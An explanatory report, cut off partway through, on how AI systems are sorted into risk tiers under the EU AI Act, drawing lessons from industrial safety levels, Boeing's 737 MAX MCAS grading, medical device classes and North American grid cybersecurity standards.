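# Sorting AI Systems into Risk Tiers: How High-Risk Categories Are Defined, Assigned and Checked

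## What does it mean to sort AI systems into risk tiers?

A risk tier is a category that a law or company assigns an AI system to, based on the harm the system could do. The same duties apply to every system in a tier, and they get heavier as the potential harm grows. A spam filter and a program that scores loan applicants may run on similar software, but an error in a credit score can keep someone from buying a house, which is much worse than missing an email. Legislators in several countries have drafted tiers for AI since 2021, when the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the first broad law on the subject. The companies that build the most capable models have also written their own tiers, based on the dangerous abilities a model shows.

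The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act entered into force in August 2024, and the European Commission describes it as a scheme of four risk levels. The Act bans nine practices at the top level, including social scoring and, since December 2026, apps that make fake nude images of people without their consent. Companies may sell and use high-risk systems, such as software for sorting CVs, only under strict duties. A third group, which includes chatbots, has transparency duties, so that people know when they are dealing with a machine. The Act leaves everything else alone, including spam filters and video games, and the Commission puts the vast majority of AI systems now in use in the EU at this level. The four-level description simplifies the law slightly. A chatbot inside a high-risk system carries both sets of duties, according to *Risk levels*, a guide from Germany's network regulator, the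 Bundesnetzagentur. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) counts only three levels, following Gasiola's earlier argument that the transparency group is not a separate level of risk.

### Severity and likelihood

Risk means the severity of a harm combined with its likelihood. The Act's definition, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, is much the same, and the relevant harms are those to health, safety and fundamental rights such as privacy. Severity and likelihood can be combined in different ways. The obvious one is to multiply the probability P(E) of each harmful event E that a system could cause by its severity s(E), then add up the results.

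Expected risk = Σ P(E) × s(E)

If risk is calculated as likelihood times severity, a 30 percent chance of a harm of 1,000 units scores 300, while a one-in-a-million chance of a harm of 100 million units scores only 100. A scheme that relied on this calculation would therefore rank the possible catastrophe below the fairly likely mishap. Gasiola and colleagues call this a blind spot, and they argue that the Act avoids it by considering severity first and likelihood afterwards, if at all. On their reading, the ban on police use of live facial recognition in public places (which has exceptions) is based on how severely the practice intrudes on people's rights, and nobody has to estimate how often it causes harm.

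Likelihood is also hard to pin down, because it depends on which event one counts. Suppose a chatbot gives seriously harmful advice once in a million conversations. The risk in any single conversation looks negligible. But if people hold ten million conversations with it in a year, the expected number of serious harms is ten, and the chance of a year with none is less than one in ten thousand. Both descriptions are correct, but an assessor would probably call the system safe based on the risk per conversation and not based on the risk per year. Gasiola and colleagues found no official EU method of calculating risk that would determine which to use.

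Severity is hard to measure because different harms have no common unit. Courts have awarded money for some injuries to rights. In *Bindl v Commission*, for example, the Commission had to pay €400 to a person whose data it had unlawfully transferred to a third country. But damage to free expression or the rule of law has no comparable price, and the Commission conceded in its impact assessment for the Act that it could not quantify effects on fundamental rights, at least in money. People can still rank such harms, which is all a tier scheme needs. They can agree that wrongly refusing someone asylum is worse than showing them an irrelevant advertisement without agreeing how many times worse.

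### Why a few tiers instead of a judgement for each system

Risk tiers let legislators do most of the work of assessing risk once, for a whole class of systems, and write criteria that others can apply to a particular product. A regulator could in principle assess every system separately, which would be more exact but take far more work. Estimating the probability of harm for one system can require searching billions of records and tracing effects far downstream, and disasters that have never happened leave no records to search. The underlying reason for sorting, according to Gasiola and colleagues, is that regulators need a way to choose which AI systems to intervene in unless they intervene in all of them.

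Risk tiers also make regulation more predictable, because developers can read the list of high-risk uses before building anything. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a non-binding text meant to help companies and regulators apply the Act, stresses that the Act's list is closed. Most systems in a sensitive field such as employment therefore stay out of the high-risk tier, and a system that falls into it does so in every member state.

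Risk tiers are coarse, so systems that pose quite different levels of danger share a label. Near a boundary, a small difference in what a product does makes a large difference to its maker's obligations. In recruitment, for example, the Commission's draft treats a tool as high-risk if it scores applicants' answers in an online assessment to determine who gets an interview, but leaves out a tool that schedules the interviews. That seems right, but many products fall somewhere between scheduling and judging applicants. Adding tiers would reduce the jump in obligations at each boundary, but would also create more boundaries to argue over.

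### Trigger, duties and decision-maker

Every tier scheme has three parts. The trigger is the fact that puts a system in a tier, such as its purpose, its capabilities or the amount of computation used to train it. The duties are the requirements that follow once the trigger applies. For high-risk systems in the EU, they include risk assessment, data quality checks, activity logs, technical documentation and human oversight. The third part is the decision about whether the trigger applies, which the developer, a regulator or an outside assessor can make.

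Legislators can change any one of these parts without changing the others. In 2026 the EU delayed the duties for its listed high-risk uses by sixteen months, to December 2027, but the delay didn't change any system's tier. Critics who call a high-risk category too broad may accept the trigger and object only that the duties are too heavy, in which case redrawing the category would not fix the problem.

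Human review can be a duty imposed on high-risk systems or part of the trigger that makes a system high-risk. Under the EU Act it is a duty, and the Commission's draft states that a developer cannot get a system out of the high-risk tier merely by requiring a person to be involved. Some American state bills made it part of the trigger instead. According to MultiState's *AI Policy Defined*, a newsletter on state legislation, proposals in Connecticut and Rhode Island would have excluded decisions in which a human had some opportunity for oversight. If a recruiter glanced at a machine's shortlist before approving it, the recruiter would be complying with a rule in Europe, though perhaps poorly. Under the American drafts, the same glance might have exempted the system from the rules altogether.

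### Model, system and use

The word "AI" covers at least three things that a trigger could attach to: a model, a system and a use. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a model consists of its trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and its architecture (the structure that arranges them). A system is the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. A use is what somebody does with the system.

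Two firms could license the same language model, one to build a tool that writes marketing copy and the other to build a tool that ranks job applicants by their CVs. A bad slogan embarrasses a company, but a skewed ranking can shut women or disabled people out of jobs without their ever learning why. The Commission's draft treats the ranking tool as high-risk. It excludes even advertising that promotes an employer as a good place to work, as long as the advertisement isn't for a particular vacancy.

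A trigger based only on the model could not tell these products apart. But if the model can do something dangerous, such as help with a cyberattack, every product that contains it may have that ability, and a list of uses is a poor way to catch it. The EU covers both cases by running two schemes side by side, perhaps for this reason. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note on the law, explains that the Act regulates systems by their risks and general-purpose models by their capabilities. General-purpose models are those that can do many tasks and go into many products. The four levels apply only to systems.

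The same AI system can also be put to uses that carry different risks. A personnel manager, for example, can paste fifty CVs into an ordinary chatbot and ask for the best five without changing the chatbot. EU law addresses this by looking at a system's intended purpose, meaning the use the developer states in its instructions, marketing and technical documents. If the sales material presents a system as good for almost anything and does not consistently rule out high-risk uses, the European Commission would count those uses as part of the intended purpose. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads this as effectively presuming that such products are high-risk, and warns that it may set a high bar.

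The line between model and system is less settled than these definitions suggest. Sun and colleagues screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, technical and policy documents, and found that the two terms are used ambiguously and inconsistently. They also found that most official definitions derive from a few texts by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The distinction can still decide legal cases. In a dispute over the app AlienChat, a Chinese court convicted the app's developers of producing obscene material. It attributed the fault to them rather than to the underlying model because it found that the components they had added led the model to produce the material.

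### Who classifies, and the two ways to get it wrong

A developer, which EU law calls a provider, builds an AI system or model and puts it on the market. A deployer uses the system in its own operations, as an employer or a power company might. One firm can be both, and a deployer can legally become a developer by changing a system's purpose. For example, an employer that buys a copywriting tool and uses it to rank job applicants may take on the developer's duties under the EU AI Act. Some American bills added a role between the two, the "integrator", for firms that build someone else's AI into software they sell.

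Under self-classification, the developer initially decides which tier its system belongs to. The Commission's draft gives developers that job in the EU, supervised by national market surveillance authorities, which can inspect products and order them off the market. This arrangement is practical because the developer knows what it built and who it intends to sell it to before the product goes on sale, which is when the duties have to be in place. If regulators decided first, they would need staff to look at every product, and tiers exist to avoid that expense.

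Whoever classifies a system can place it in a tier that is too low or too high. Under-classification means placing it lower than the rules require, by mistake or on purpose. An applicant-ranking tool then goes on sale without the data checks, logs or human oversight that might have exposed a bias. Over-classification means placing a system higher than the rules require. A firm that treats its interview scheduler as high-risk spends money on documentation that protects nobody, and the label may lead customers to go without a harmless and useful product. The added cost is a greater burden for smaller companies because they have less revenue to cover it.

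When an assessor has only a rough estimate of how likely a harm is, missing fewer dangerous systems tends to mean burdening more safe ones. Using the high end of the estimate has this effect, and using the low end does the reverse. The data can't determine which end to use, because the choice depends on how much worse one thinks it is to miss a dangerous system than to burden a safe one.

A developer is badly placed to classify its own system impartially. Over-classification burdens the developer with compliance work and lost sales, while much of the harm from under-classification falls on job applicants, borrowers and patients who had no part in the decision. The law firm Gowling WLG writes in *EU AI Act Commission publishes draft guidelines on identifying high-risk AI systems* that the classification determines the compliance burden, the cost of deployment and sometimes whether a company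 can use the system at all.

Gasiola and colleagues call the likely result "risk hacking", meaning choosing whichever reading of risk gives the convenient answer. A developer might count harm per conversation when harm per year would look worse. It might also benefit from collecting little data on how its product behaves, because it could then report that it has observed no harms and that their probability is therefore zero. Gasiola and colleagues infer this from incentives and report no company that has done these things. EU officials have addressed a related possibility, that a developer could split one product into several modules, each too modest to count as high-risk alone. Under the Commission's draft, assessors must treat components that jointly shape a decision about a person as a single system.

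A cautious legal department may still prefer the higher tier in a doubtful case. Fines under the Act depend on a company's worldwide turnover or a set amount, whichever is higher, according to the Council of the EU's *Artificial intelligence act* page, and a scandal over a mislabelled product can cost more than the paperwork would have. But fines and scandals deter only to the extent that someone is likely to discover the error, and the developer holds most of the evidence that would reveal it.

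## What did aviation, medicine and the power grid learn from grading risk?

Aircraft makers, medical device companies and electric utilities have graded the risks of their own equipment for decades, and they too save money when the grade is low. In a few cases, outsiders have reviewed the grades in detail. The fullest record concerns the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed twice within five months, killing 346 people. Boeing had rated the software failure behind both crashes two categories below the most severe.

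### Industrial shutdown systems

A chemical plant may have a system that closes a valve when the pressure in a reactor climbs too high. The system can sit idle for years but must work when needed. Under IEC 61508, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission, engineers assign safety functions like this one to four safety integrity levels (SILs) based on how reliable they need to be. For a function that acts only on demand, the measure is the average probability that it fails when needed, according to the 61508 Association's workshop slides, *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024). Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels* gives the range for each level.

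| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

The risk reduction factor is one divided by the probability of failure. Suppose that without any protection the pressure would reach a dangerous level once every ten years, and that the company will accept a ruptured reactor no more than once in 2,000 years. The shutdown system then has to satisfy

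0.1 per year × P(failure on demand) ≤ 0.0005 per year

so its probability of failure can be at most 0.005. That is a risk reduction factor of 200, and the system needs SIL 2. A reference chart from PR electronics, a maker of industrial equipment, derives the target level from the risk reduction factor in the same way.

Now suppose the reactor also has a mechanical relief valve that works nine times out of ten. Dangerous pressure gets past the valve only once in a hundred years, so the shutdown system can fail one time in 20, and SIL 1 is enough. Counting the valve has lowered the required level by one, although the shutdown system itself hasn't changed. This is reasonable if the valve is that reliable and doesn't fail for the same reasons as the shutdown system.

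Engineers then check whether the hardware meets the target. For a single valve, the usual approximation is

average P(failure on demand) ≈ λ × T / 2

where λ is the rate at which the valve develops dangerous faults that nobody notices, and T is the time between tests. A valve that develops such a fault once a century on average, and that the operator tests every year, has a failure probability of 0.01 × 1 / 2 = 0.005. It just qualifies for the first version of the reactor. If the operator tests it every two years, the probability doubles and the valve no longer meets the target.

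The plant operator, rather than the supplier, chooses the level because so much depends on the surroundings and the upkeep. The same valve could guard a water tank or a tank of chlorine, and only the operator knows which. In the life cycle that the engineering company ABB describes, the supplier designs equipment to meet the operator's target, and the operator tests the equipment in use. IEC 61508 also calls for an independent assessment. The assessor has to be more independent of the project as the level rises, up to a separate organisation for SIL 4.

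The inputs are the weak point, because how often the pressure would climb and how many ruptures are acceptable are partly matters of judgement. The IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), the part of the standard about choosing a level, illustrates several methods, some numerical and some not, and says the choice depends on the industry and the circumstances. Two competent teams could therefore use different methods to grade the same reactor.

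Equipment that engineers understand less well must meet a stricter test. PR electronics' chart separates simple devices, which have well-defined ways of failing, from complex ones such as microprocessors. Without a backup, a simple device can qualify for SIL 3 if at least 90 percent of its failures are harmless or caught by its diagnostics, while a complex device needs at least 99 percent.

The probabilities in the table apply to random hardware faults. Software doesn't wear out, and a bug causes the same failure whenever the same conditions arise, so there is no steady rate to measure. For software, IEC 61508 instead prescribes development and testing methods that get more demanding at each level.

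### Aircraft

An aircraft manufacturer grades each way a system could fail by how bad the effect would be, and the grade determines how rare the failure must be. In the European definitions that Bentley (2024) summarises for a training firm, for instance, a minor failure calls only for actions well within the crew's capabilities.

| Grade | Typical effect | Maximum probability per flight hour | Software level |
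|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins | 1 in 1,000 | D |
| Major | Reduced control, or a noticeably heavier workload for the crew | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Hazardous | The crew may be unable to cope; a few people may die | 1 in 10 million | B |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | A |

A fleet of 1,000 airliners that each fly 3,000 hours a year would take more than 300 years to reach one billion hours. The software levels come from DO-178C, a standard that the industry wrote and regulators accept. Developers must meet 71 objectives for level A and 26 for level D. As in industrial control, nobody gives the software itself a probability of failure.

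The manufacturer and its suppliers do the grading, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, reviews it. The grade strongly affects the design. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, quotes FAA guidance on small aircraft that rules out designs in which a single component's failure leads to catastrophe. A system with a lower grade may not need a backup. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the current guidance for large airliners, presents its methods as a supplement to engineering judgement, which failed in the case of the 737 MAX.

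### How Boeing graded MCAS

The 737 MAX had larger engines than its predecessor, and in some manoeuvres they tended to lift the nose. Boeing countered this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved the stabilizer, a surface on the tail, to push the nose down. Because of false sensor readings, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and four times on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both crews lost control, and both aircraft crashed.

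Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate when it shouldn't. It graded that failure "major" in normal flight, according to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). Boeing based this grade on the assumption that pilots would readily notice the problem, be able to counter it without exceptional skill or strength, act immediately to relieve the force on the controls, and follow the procedure they had memorised for a stabilizer that moves on its own. FAA guidance allowed these assumptions, and Boeing made them for all its models. Boeing treated the pilots as a second safeguard that justified a lower grade, like the relief valve in the reactor example.

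Boeing tested the assumptions in a simulator by moving the stabilizer as MCAS would and observing how pilots responded. But it didn't simulate the faulty sensor that could set MCAS off. On the real flights, the same fault also made the control column shake, which warns of a stall, and produced alerts that the speed and altitude readings disagreed, so the crews had to diagnose several apparent problems at once. The NTSB examined both crashes and an earlier flight on the Lion Air aircraft, and found that the pilots on all three flights didn't respond as Boeing had assumed. The earlier flight landed safely after a third pilot, who happened to be in the cockpit, recognised what was happening.

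Boeing also assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. In 2012 one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds in a simulator and described the result as catastrophic. Certain failures count as catastrophic and require specific safeguards if pilots need at least ten seconds to counter them, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds*. One slow response doesn't prove that the grade was wrong, and a second Boeing pilot reacted faster. But airline pilots would probably do worse than test pilots. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a panel of American and foreign regulators, points out that a test pilot knows which malfunction is coming. The panel found no clear basis for the FAA's guidance on reaction times. Boeing did not tell the FAA about the ten-second result,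 and no rule required it to.

In March 2016 Boeing changed its MCAS software so that it could move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees instead of 0.6 and act at lower speeds. Boeing had pilots try the new version in a simulator and left its hazard grade unchanged. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had not consistently updated its hazard assessment as the design changed, and had not evaluated the possible effects in the cockpit.

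The panel also objected to some of Boeing's arithmetic. For less common flight conditions, Boeing had graded the failure "hazardous", which has a target probability of one in 10 million. To reach that target, Boeing multiplied the probability that the system would fail by a one-in-1,000 probability that the aircraft would be in those conditions. That meant a system that failed once in 10,000 hours would meet the target. The panel did not consider this a standard approach, and believed that the one-in-1,000 figure was meant for choosing which flight tests to run.

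MCAS relied on one sensor at a time because Boeing had not graded the failure as severe enough to require a backup. Boeing had already built a safer version for the Air Force's KC-46 tanker. That version used at least two sensors, moved the stabilizer only once per activation, and let pilots stop it by pulling back on the stick.

### Boeing's employees as the FAA's reviewers

Boeing's own staff did much of the FAA's checking. American law lets the FAA delegate certification work to qualified private parties, and most aviation regulators do something similar because manufacturers employ so many of the experts. The FAA at first kept the authority to approve the stabilizer's safety analysis, which covered MCAS. Boeing submitted a revision in November 2016, and in December the FAA accepted it and delegated approval of the analysis to Boeing's unit of authorised employees. In January 2017 the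 FAA rejected a second MCAS-related analysis because it needed corrections, and at the same time delegated approval of the corrected version to Boeing. The FAA certified the aircraft that March.

The authorised employees worked for Boeing but represented the FAA. In an internal Boeing survey from 2016, 39 percent of respondents perceived "undue pressure", and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. In December 2015, an authorised engineer emailed colleagues to ask whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. At a Boeing meeting the following June, participants concluded that other systems would react to a faulty sensor and that MCAS needed no redesign. One of those reactions was the shaking of the control column, which later added to the demands on the crews' attention. The House committee found that the engineer's concerns never reached the FAA.

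Boeing's description of the software also affected how closely it was checked. At a 2013 meeting, employees agreed to present MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it a new function might mean "a greater certification and training impact". FAA engineers then gave it less attention than they might have given something new. A developer can therefore reduce oversight by making a product sound familiar, even without misstating how severe a failure would be.

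The inquiries disagreed about how much blame to assign. The House committee's Democratic staff, who wrote its report, accused Boeing of concealment and the FAA of being captured by the company it regulated. Boeing replied that it had repeatedly told the FAA about MCAS's expanded design, and that FAA personnel had watched the system operate during test flights. The Department of Transportation inspector general's audit, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes* (2021), found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. It also found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and that the delegation arrangement did not give Boeing's representatives enough independence.

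The Joint Authorities Technical Review did not consider delegation unsafe as long as the regulator stays engaged. But it found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate. That finding holds whatever Boeing's motives were, because the FAA would have missed an honest mistake just as easily. According to HSToday, when the FAA recertified the aircraft in November 2020, it decided itself whether the design changes complied with the rules.

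### Medical devices and software

The US sorts medical devices into three classes by how much regulation they need to be reasonably safe and effective. Class I devices, such as elastic bandages, must meet general rules, such as those on manufacturing quality. Class II devices, such as powered wheelchairs, must also meet requirements specific to their type, and the maker usually has to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Class III devices, such as implanted pacemakers, generally need full approval, for which the maker must submit evidence that the device itself is safe and effective.

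The FDA classifies types of device in advance, and each manufacturer works out which type its product matches. If a product matches none of them, it starts in class III and stays there until the FDA agrees to lower it. The maker of a new type of device therefore has a reason to go to the FDA and explain why its risk is modest. Boeing had the opposite incentive with MCAS, because an unfamiliar function would have attracted more scrutiny than a familiar one.

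Putting a product in a high-risk class does little to protect people if the duties meant for that class aren't applied. Some metal-on-metal hip implants were in class III, the FDA's highest risk class, but for decades the agency let companies sell them by showing equivalence to older devices, because it had not issued the order requiring full approval. DePuy, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, recalled one of these implants in 2010 after many patients needed a second operation. The FDA began to require full approval for such implants in 2016.

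The EU has four classes of medical devices (I, IIa, IIb and III), and the manufacturer applies the classification rules itself. For most class I devices, it can also declare compliance itself. From class IIa upwards, it needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that a government has authorised to assess products. The manufacturer's choice of class therefore determines whether any outsider examines the product before it goes on sale. EU conformity assessment for AI borrows from this system.

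Manufacturers placed a lot of medical software in class I under the EU's older rules. Rule 11 of the Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, puts much of it higher. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa. It belongs in class IIb if those decisions could seriously worsen someone's health or lead to surgery, and in class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. Software that monitors the body is class IIa, or IIb if it tracks vital signs whose changes could put the patient in immediate danger. All other software is in class I.

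Rule 11 refers to what a decision may cause but not to how likely that is. Read literally, it could put almost any diagnostic program in class III, because a missed disease can kill. The EU's guidance is less strict because it takes into account how serious the patient's condition is and how much the software contributes to the decision, so a program that only informs a doctor can get a lower class than one that makes the diagnosis. The lower class is reasonable if doctors weigh the program's output against other evidence, but if they tend to accept whatever it suggests, the class depends on a safeguard that doesn't exist, much as Boeing's grade did.

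Moving products into higher classes also created more work than the notified bodies could handle, which was partly why the EU postponed the deadlines for older devices in 2023. Software that had moved up from class I got until the end of 2028 to comply if its maker met certain conditions. Legislators can raise a product's class by amending a sentence, but training enough people to assess the reclassified products takes years.

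### The power grid

The early cybersecurity rules for the North American grid left classification almost entirely to the companies. In 2006, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the grid, proposed CIP-002-1. This standard required each company to identify its critical assets using a risk-based method, according to a summary by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees NERC. A critical asset was one whose loss or damage would affect the reliability of the grid, such as an important substation. The computer equipment behind these assets then had to meet the other security standards, so a company that found no critical assets had little more to do.

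NERC surveyed the companies about how they had applied the standard in the second half of 2008. Michael Assante, NERC's chief security officer, reported the results to the industry in *Critical Cyber Asset Identification* (Assante, 2009). Only 31 percent of the separate companies that responded had identified any critical assets, and 23 percent had identified a critical piece of computer equipment. Assante found the overall figures unsurprising because most of the smaller companies own nothing that matters much to the wider grid. He was more concerned that only 29 percent of the owners and operators of power plants, and fewer than 63 percent of the owners of transmission lines, had identified a critical asset.

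These figures don't prove that any particular company misclassified its equipment. They count companies, so a utility with one small generator has the same weight as one that supplies a large city. NERC's audits under the standard also had not yet begun. Assante wrote that the data suggested some qualifying assets were missing from the lists. In two groups of companies, 73 percent had reported no critical assets, and he promised further analysis of whether that was possible.

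The companies saved money by naming few critical assets, but they may also have made an honest mistake by considering only random failures. Engineers design the grid to keep running after the loss of any single large component, and sometimes several, so an engineer who asks whether it could survive without a particular substation will usually conclude that it could, and that the substation isn't critical. Assante argued that this reasoning works for random failures but not for an intelligent attacker, who might take control of every device in a substation, or in several substations, at once. The attacker could also misuse the equipment instead of just switching it off.

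Assante also criticised the starting point. Many companies seemed to have begun with an empty list and added assets that they could show to be critical. He suggested that they instead assume everything is critical and rule out whatever they could show is not. The two approaches would give the same list if the companies had complete information, but when they are unsure about an asset, only the second approach protects it. The FDA takes the second approach to new types of device.

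FERC (2009) attributed the problem to the standard, which gave companies significant discretion over what counted as critical. It had already directed NERC to arrange for outsiders to review and approve the lists. NERC eventually relied mainly on fixed criteria. It proposed a fourth version of the standards in February 2011, and a fifth version that took effect in July 2016 sorted the grid's computer systems into high, medium and low impact. The most important control centres are high impact. Systems that could disrupt at least 1,500 megawatts of generation at one plant are medium impact. The remaining systems on the main grid are low impact and have lighter duties, so a company can no longer avoid all duties by reporting that nothing it owns is critical.

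An auditor can check a power plant's capacity far more easily than a company's private method of assessing risk. With a cutoff at 1,500 megawatts, though, a plant of 1,490 megawatts gets lighter treatment than one of 1,510. The owner of a larger plant can also divide its controls so that no single system can disrupt 1,500 megawatts, which keeps all of them in the low category. This isn't necessarily evasion, since an attacker who breaks into one system can then do less damage. But if the systems run the same software, the attacker may be able to break into all of them in the same way.

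### What carries over to AI

Engineers can estimate how often a valve fails because thousands of similar valves have operated in similar conditions. Without such records, they must rely on testing. If a system passes n independent trials in a row, one can be about 95 percent confident that its probability of failure is below 3/n. So 600 successful trials would support the failure probability of 0.005 that the shutdown system needed. Supporting a rate of one failure per billion hours would take three billion hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years for a single machine.

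A developer could use the same formula for a chatbot. Three million conversations without a serious harm would suggest that fewer than one in a million goes badly wrong, but only if future conversations resemble the ones in the test. Users find new purposes for a general-purpose model, attackers look for inputs that make it fail, and the developer may replace it within months. A safety integrity level also applies to a specific function, such as closing a valve above a certain pressure, and a general-purpose model has no single function whose failures an assessor could count. A company that used the model only to decide when to close a valve would have such a function, but it would still struggle to show that the model's errors are as rare as SIL 2 requires.

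Regulators can sort AI systems into tiers without knowing their failure rates, because aviation and industrial control never had failure rates for ordinary software either. Those fields grade the consequences of failure and require more careful development where the consequences are worse. Regulators can copy the grades more easily than the development methods that made them useful. At the higher levels of DO-178C, engineers trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it and test that code thoroughly. They can't do this for a large language model, because its behaviour comes from billions of numbers set during training.

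The MCAS case bears directly on proposals to put an AI system in a lower tier because a person reviews its output, as some American state bills would have done. According to the NTSB, a joint study by the FAA and industry noted in 2002 that manufacturers had no method for estimating the probability of human error with a particular design. After the crashes, the Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that manufacturers justify the reaction times they assume for each failure, taking into account everything else happening in the cockpit. A developer of recruitment software could similarly plant known errors in its shortlists and count how many of the errors busy recruiters catch. Without such evidence, a regulator has little reason to accept human review as grounds for a lower tier.

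Developers would also need to regrade a system when it changes. Boeing kept the same grade after increasing the stabilizer's maximum movement about fourfold, and an AI developer can change a product just as much by swapping in a newer model.

Assante's argument about substations may apply even more strongly to AI. If a thousand companies build the same model into their products, each might correctly conclude that the economy could manage without its own product. But a flaw in the model could make all thousand products fail on the same day, and none of the companies' assessments would have covered that possibility.

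## How does the EU decide which AI systems are high-risk?

Under Article 6 of the AI Act, an AI system can become high-risk by two routes. The product route covers AI in goods that EU safety law already regulates, such as lifts and medical devices. The listed-use route covers AI that a developer intends for certain sensitive purposes, such as choosing whom to hire, and it has exceptions for minor tasks. The rules on the European Commission's *Article 6* page come down to this:

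High-risk = (Annex I product or safety component AND outside assessment required) OR (Annex III use AND (profiling OR no exception applies))

Annex I lists product laws, and Annex III lists uses. The developer works through the test before putting the system on the market, so a system can be high-risk before anyone has used it. The developer must also check whether its software counts as AI. The Act covers systems that infer from their inputs how to produce predictions, recommendations or decisions, so a program that only follows rules written by a person generally falls outside it.

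### The product route

The laws in Annex I cover products such as toys, lifts, pressure equipment, gas appliances, medical devices, cars and aircraft. Sometimes the AI system is itself a product under one of these laws. For example, a program that looks for tumours in X-rays is a medical device. In other cases, the system is a safety component of a product. Either way, it is high-risk only if the law also requires an outside body to assess the product.

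Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, an AI system can be a safety component in two ways. The first is to have a safety function, meaning that the developer intends it to prevent or reduce danger. An example is a system that predicts a runaway rise in pressure and shuts the equipment down. The second is to be dangerous when it fails, whatever its purpose. AI that adjusts combustion in a household gas boiler is meant to save fuel, but it is a safety component if a fault could make the boiler give off carbon monoxide. AI that learns when a family wants the heating on is not a safety component, as long as the worst result of a fault is a cold house or a higher bill.

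The failure test is harder to avoid through careful wording than the safety-function test, because a developer decides what its system is for but not what happens when it breaks. Assessors applying the failure test have to examine the system's design and the ways it could fail, whereas the main evidence of a safety function is the instructions and sales material. The Commission wants the danger to be more than theoretical but doesn't specify a probability, so assessors have no numerical targets like those engineers use for industrial shutdown systems.

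Some companies feared that the definition of a safety component would cover harmless features. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 to exclude AI used solely for the non-safety aspects of matters such as convenience, performance and quality control. A system whose failure would endanger health and safety still counts, so the amendment doesn't help the maker of the boiler controller. It may help when only property is at risk, because the clause that limits the exclusion mentions only health and safety, while the Act's definition of a safety component also mentions danger to property. A convenience feature that could flood an empty building might therefore escape the high-risk tier, unless a court reads the two provisions together.

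The other condition of the product route is an outside assessment. EU law usually lets manufacturers of simple, low-risk products assess their own work, but for other products a notified body must take part. Some laws also let the manufacturer do without the notified body if it follows harmonised standards, which are technical standards that European standards organisations write at the Commission's request.

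The European Commission considers a product's AI high-risk even if the manufacturer takes the middle course. The manufacturer could argue that the law doesn't require an outside assessment of its product, but in the Commission's view, legislators singled out the product for closer scrutiny and the manufacturer has only chosen how to undergo it. If the choice of procedure mattered, a toymaker could lower the tier of its AI by choosing a different one. The July amendment supports the Commission, because it lets makers of products with high-risk AI keep the option of self-assessment. That would make little sense if having the option took the AI out of the tier.

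To use the option, a manufacturer must also follow harmonised standards, or substitutes issued by the Commission, that cover all the Act's technical requirements for high-risk AI. The standards organisations missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of these standards, on quality management, according to the European Parliament. If the rest are late again, manufacturers may have to use notified bodies instead.

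The product route relies on the risk classes in older laws, so a manufacturer that misapplies those classes can also misclassify its AI under the AI Act. For example, if a manufacturer wrongly placed its diagnostic AI in class I of the medical device rules, which generally requires no notified body, the AI would also stay out of the AI Act's high-risk tier unless it had one of the uses in Annex III.

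Most of the AI Act's duties don't apply directly to high-risk AI in cars, aircraft or, since July 2026, machinery, because the laws on these products are in a separate part of Annex I. For machinery, the Commission must add matching requirements to the machinery rules, to apply by August 2028. AI that stops a factory robot when someone walks into its path can still be high-risk, but most of its maker's duties will be in the machinery rules.

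### The listed uses

Annex III covers eight areas:

- biometrics, such as recognising faces
- critical infrastructure
- education and vocational training
- employment
- essential private and public services, such as credit and welfare benefits
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- the justice system and democratic processes

Only certain uses within each area are high-risk, and some of the distinctions are narrow. Software that evaluates a person's creditworthiness is high-risk, but software that evaluates a company's isn't. The European Commission would also exclude software that assesses a business owner's creditworthiness when the owner backs the company's loan, because the company is the main beneficiary. The owner could still lose as much from a mistaken score as someone applying for a personal loan.

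Whether a system is high-risk can also depend on whom its user is working for. Several of the law enforcement uses cover only systems for public authorities or those acting on their behalf. An accounting firm that uses AI to meet its legal duty to detect money laundering is acting for itself, so its software isn't high-risk under the law enforcement heading. A similar program used by the police could be.

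### The exceptions

A system with a listed use can still fall outside the high-risk tier if the developer can show that it meets at least one of the four conditions in Article 6(3).

1. It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by the year group that each child is applying for.
2. It improves the result of something a person has already finished, for example by flagging contradictions in a written decision.
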